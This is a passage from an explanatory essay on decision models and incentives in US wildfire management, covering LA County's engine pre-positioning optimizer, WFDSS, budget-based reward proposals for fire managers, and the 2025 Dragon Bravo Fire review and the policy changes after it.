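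FSim, the simulator used to produce the national maps of burn probability, was originally developed for FPA. The agencies kept FSim but gave up the program that was meant to turn its estimates into budgets.

### Placing engines for the next day

The Los Angeles County Fire Department decides each day where to station extra engines and firefighters the next day. For years its officers relied on their own judgment, usually reinforcing any of the county's 21 sub-areas where the burning index, a measure of how hard a fire would be to contain, was unusually high. In 2019, Zachary Scholz, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School, built an optimizer for this decision. *A New Simulation-Optimization Model for Wildland Fire Resource Pre-Positioning* (Seeberger, 2020) describes an improved version that the department received in October 2020 and began using daily.

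Scholz's model minimized the expected number of people displaced by fires, within a budget. It needed a forecast of how much land each fire would burn, and Seeberger concluded from the fires of 2015–2018 that nobody could predict this accurately from the data. The new version estimates something easier, how much fire the crews could enclose in the first 30 minutes. In the simulation, engines arrive and firefighters lay hose along both sides of the fire. Seeberger simulated more than 3 million combinations of crews and equipment, 1,000 times each, and fitted formulas to the results. The optimizer uses these formulas in place of the simulation, much as McGregor's team used a surrogate for the Deschutes.

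The main term of the new objective combines the area crews can contain with the number of people living there. In a simplified example with invented figures, one more engine would enclose an extra 10 acres of any fire in either of two places:

| Sub-area | Chance of a fire | Extra acres contained | People per acre | Expected people protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 2% | 10 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Canyon | 6% | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |

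The fire engine goes to the suburb, although a fire is three times as likely in the canyon. A rule based only on the burning index would probably send it to the canyon. The department's job is to protect people, and no one had asked it to manage habitat, though an ecologist might object that uninhabited chaparral gets almost no weight.

In response to the officers' comments, Seeberger added to the model hand crews, the steepness of the ground and how easily engines can reach it. Seeberger also gave officers a way to check the program's advice. They can enter their own plan and see how it scores, or fix part of a plan and let the program work out the rest. The objective, however, changed mostly because attempts to predict burned area failed.

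Evidence that the model improves protection is thin. Its plans took about half as long to compute as the older version's. Its plan for 6 December 2017 would have reinforced the Beverly Hills sub-area, where a 422-acre fire started that day. Neither the department's actual plan, which was very expensive, nor the older model's plan sent extra crews there. On several days in autumn 2020, the new model's plans also appeared cheaper than the officers' plans.

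Those are only a few days, and Seeberger chose one of them knowing where the fire had been. The gains in containment and people protected are the model's estimates. A much better test would count fires stopped or houses saved over several seasons, including the days when the engines were in the wrong place. The thesis covers only the first weeks of use, so it doesn't show whether the department kept the program.

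### What the adopted models have in common

The county model has one owner, a narrow objective and a horizon of a day, and each of these features probably helped it get used. But a narrow objective is not enough, because the first version of FPA also reduced everything to a single score and failed. A single owner is not necessary, since computed policies have guided duck and horseshoe crab harvests for years, and many states share those harvests. A short horizon is not necessary either, as the prairie programme's optimizer has a horizon of centuries.

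The models that agencies used each informed a decision that someone already had to make on a daily or yearly schedule. People saw the results soon enough to notice a bad recommendation, and they could overrule it. FPA also informed a yearly decision, but following it could have permanently cost an office part of its budget, whereas an engine sent to Beverly Hills can return the next evening. In the Deschutes, much of the benefit of letting a fire burn would come years after the manager who took the risk had left the job.

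There are too few cases to separate these explanations. The people who built the adopted models also worked closely with the agencies that would use them, and this may matter more for adoption than any mathematical feature of the models.

### Tools that leave the choice to the manager

Federal managers do use software when a fire starts. They have to record their strategy in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), which brings together maps, forecasts of fire spread and information about what is at risk. The Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026) summarizes the main strategies as follows:

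| Strategy | What it means |
|---|---|
| Full suppression | Put the fire out entirely |
| Confine and contain | Keep the fire inside a chosen perimeter, using natural or built barriers |
| Point or zone protection | Defend particular buildings or resources without stopping the whole fire |
| Monitoring | Let the fire burn for its ecological benefits and check that it stays within set limits |

WFDSS helps a manager compare these strategies and justify one. It has no reward function that ranks them, and it doesn't calculate how today's choice will affect fires 20 years from now. The procedure it replaced was similar in this respect. Donovan and Brown describe it as a process for analyzing a decision, in which managers compared the costs, damage and chances of success of several strategies. The managers also had instructions to leave out the benefits of fire.

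Another tool, the Stratified Cost Index, uses a fire's size, its surroundings and the property nearby to estimate how much it will cost to fight. Officials can then identify fires that cost far more than expected. But the estimate is based on past fires, so if crews have routinely fought a certain kind of fire too hard, the cost of doing so again will look normal.

Some forests have also divided their land in advance into potential operational delineations, or PODs, which are areas bounded by roads, ridgetops, water or other features where crews have a fair chance of stopping a fire. *Evaluating spatiotemporal tradeoffs under alternative fuel management and suppression policies* (Thompson, Riley et al., 2017) used the PODs of the Sierra National Forest in California, which had developed them while revising its land management plan. If lightning strikes inside a POD, the manager can already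 see where crews might hold the fire and what it could damage before it gets there. Managers must still decide whether to let the POD burn, but part of that argument can take place before a fire starts.

The same researchers had planned to compare costs over a century, as the Deschutes studies did, but decided against it. They doubted they could credibly predict the returns, given uncertainty about climate, new housing, timber markets and firefighting technology. They also wanted to spend more effort on linking fuel treatment to plans for fighting fires.

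Their caution is reasonable, but a very short horizon would leave out most of the benefit of letting a fire burn. About 25 years might be a sensible compromise for a forest like the Deschutes, because nearly all the savings Houtman's team found came within that time. Over shorter periods, the Sierra simulations also suggested that a less aggressive response would produce burned areas that limit later fires. Thinned or deliberately burned ground did much less in a typical year because wildfires rarely reached it, and the median saving in suppression costs was zero.

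### The reward a fire manager faces

Federal policy has allowed managers to use wildfires to benefit the land for more than 50 years, yet they still suppress the great majority. *Towards a Theory of Default Suppression* (Fillmore, 2023) examined why by reviewing 23 earlier papers and conducting two sets of interviews with Forest Service staff. The dissertation concludes that letting a fire burn is the riskier decision for the person who makes it. Managers may be unsure how the fire will behave or lack the crews to watch it for weeks. Some have had a bad experience before. They can also lose credibility with local people and politicians if a fire they let burn goes wrong, whereas everybody expects suppression.

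Donovan and Brown put this in mathematical form in 2005. They assume that a manager chooses the amount of suppression, S, to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(D(S), F(S))\right]$$

U is the manager's utility, D is the fire's damage, and F is firefighter safety. U doesn't include the benefits of fire. It also doesn't include the cost of suppression, because a national account pays it and a manager who spends less can't use the savings for anything else. The manager therefore keeps adding crews and aircraft as long as they reduce the damage at all, unless the work becomes too dangerous or no more are available.

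The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, compare this with the public's interest. In this example, suppression always succeeds and is as safe for the crews as letting the fire burn. If the manager lets the fire burn, it has a 2 percent chance of escaping and destroying $50 million of property.

| | Suppress | Let burn |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of crews now | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Cost of later fires, discounted | 3.0 | 1.0 |
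| Average damage from an escape | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total for the public** | **5.0** | **2.1** |
| **Part that the manager counts** | **0** | **1.0** |

Letting the fire burn would leave the public $2.9 million better off on average, but the manager suppresses it. Better forecasts would not help much, because even if they showed that the chance of escape was only 0.1 percent, the manager would still count $50,000 of expected damage from letting the fire burn and nothing to offset it. This manager would therefore have good reason to ignore a policy computed to minimize the public's total cost.

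Donovan and Brown say that many real managers do think about costs. Still, the fire managers surveyed by Calkin and colleagues expected to choose more expensive strategies, other things being equal. Concern for firefighters' safety can also make a manager hold back from fighting a fire, as it did at the Tamarack Fire.

In *A Risk-Based Approach to Wildland Fire Budgetary Planning*, Thompson, Calkin and colleagues collected further evidence from inside the Forest Service. In one survey, officials who run national forests and districts rated willingness to take risks among the traits the agency rewarded least. Another study found that suppression costs rose with media coverage and with the seniority of local politicians. From 2002 to 2009, the agency moved more than $2.3 billion from other programmes to pay for firefighting and recovered only $1.85 billion of it. A manager who orders another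 aircraft sees the benefit on a single fire, while the whole agency shares the cost.

Managers also worry about the courts. *Letting wildfires burn* notes that an officer who could have suppressed a fire and didn't can be held liable for deaths and damaged property. The personal risk in civil cases is probably smaller than this suggests, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant when someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work. That law doesn't protect employees from criminal charges, and even an investigation that leads to no penalty can take up years of a career. Fear of liability can affect a decision even if a court would never impose it.

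### Paying managers to accept some fire

Donovan and Brown proposed changing what managers have to gain. Each would receive a fixed yearly budget, K, plus an amount b for every hectare that burned:

$$\text{budget} = K + b \times \text{hectares burned}$$

Unspent money, or a deficit, would carry over to the next year. In their example, K is $50,000, b is $50, and a fire would burn 1,000 hectares if nobody fought it. If the manager leaves it alone, $100,000 remains for the rest of the season. If the manager spends $20,000 and saves 100 hectares, $75,000 remains. Suppression then costs $25,000, and the extra $5,000 represents the ecological benefits the land has lost. To take those benefits into account, the manager only needs to care about having enough money for the next fire.

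The formula is a crude reward function because it pays the same $50 for a hectare where a light fire cleared the undergrowth as for one where a crown fire killed every tree. Donovan and Brown rely on the manager's dislike of damage to distinguish the two, and would let b vary between sites. They also point out that the plan works only if managers believe the limit is real. If managers expect Congress to cover the deficit after a bad summer, they have little incentive to save.

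In 2013, Thompson, Calkin and colleagues described what was still a proposal to judge each forest against the yearly suppression cost that FSim would predict for it. A manager who reduced the fuel would lower that prediction, and the agency could eventually turn the prediction into something like an insurance premium. This would reward work that brings benefits over many seasons. But managers would be judged against predictions from a simulator that has underestimated fire in the western mountains, so a forest could look wasteful because its predicted cost was too low.

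### The Dragon Bravo Fire

On 4 July 2025, lightning started a fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon. Two days later, the national park's superintendent chose to confine and contain it. The superintendent renewed that strategy on 9 and 11 July without any documented check that it could still work, according to the Department of the Interior's review. During this period, the fire crossed a road that crews had planned to use as a control line. Officials had not fully included the nearby hotel, cabins and staff housing in the area covered by their plan in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS).

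Arizona Agenda's *The burn and the blame* reports that winds of about 40 miles an hour drove the fire towards those buildings on 12 July. The fire destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge and dozens of other structures. By the time crews fully contained it on 29 September, it had burned 145,504 acres, and suppression had cost an estimated $141 million. That is about 57 times the average saving that Houtman's team calculated for letting a fire burn in the Deschutes. The comparison is rough, because the places differ and some of the suppression cost might have been incurred under any strategy. Still, one escaped fire can cancel the savings from dozens that stay under control, even without counting the loss of the lodge.

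The Park Service first defended its decisions, saying that the winds had been far stronger than forecast and that the fire had been under "full suppression" from the outset. ABC15's *NPS defends the handling of Dragon Bravo Fire* points out that only days earlier the agency had posted that it was using a "confine and contain" strategy, which allowed for fire's natural role while limiting the risk to buildings. The review found that park staff did not all use the terms for fire strategies in the same way. With such inconsistent terms, the public has little chance of knowing what a fire's managers were trying to achieve.

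Reviewers blamed leadership more than drought or wind. The superintendent was also the official in charge of the fire strategy, and people with the authority to make decisions did not always have the relevant expertise. More crews were available elsewhere in the country, but managers did not order enough in time. *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge* (Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that poor communication delayed the use of fire retardant for several days, until after the lodge had burned. Reviewers recommended that leaders regularly reconsider their strategy as the weather, the fire and the available crews change.

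The main criticism in these findings is that managers repeated a decision after the facts behind it had changed, not that confining a fire is always a mistake. A good MDP policy would avoid this because the manager checks the new state before each decision. But the Deschutes policies would not have helped, because they cover only one decision, made when a fire starts, about whether to suppress it or let it burn. They have no option to confine a fire for a week and then call for more crews, and their reward functions leave out buildings.

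The review also warrants some caution because the Department of the Interior was examining one of its own agencies while moving control of firefighting into a new department-wide service. A finding that park managers were poorly organized supports that change.

### Federal policy after the fire

The political reaction was quick and came from both parties. On 21 July 2025, the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2025) asked two inspectors general to investigate why the fire had been "allowed to burn for days". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, a Republican, later blamed the Park Service in testimony to a House committee, according to GearJunkie. The review says it does not attribute fault to individual employees, but the superintendent's retirement followed its release, as KNPR's *After scathing report on Grand Canyon wildfire, park superintendent announces retirement* (2026) reported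 on 25 November. Whatever the reason for the retirement, managers elsewhere may well see a connection.

The strategies listed in the August 2026 review still include monitoring a fire for its ecological benefits, so managers formally have that option. But an executive order in June 2025 required the Departments of the Interior and Agriculture to consolidate their wildfire programmes, and Interior has since created its own Wildland Fire Service. In November 2026 that service told the Associated Press that Interior now sees a need to fight wildfires in a "unified and aggressive" way. The Forest Service belongs to Agriculture, so this statement does not determine what managers in the Deschutes may do. It does make it harder for a national park manager to defend a decision to let a fire burn if the fire escapes.
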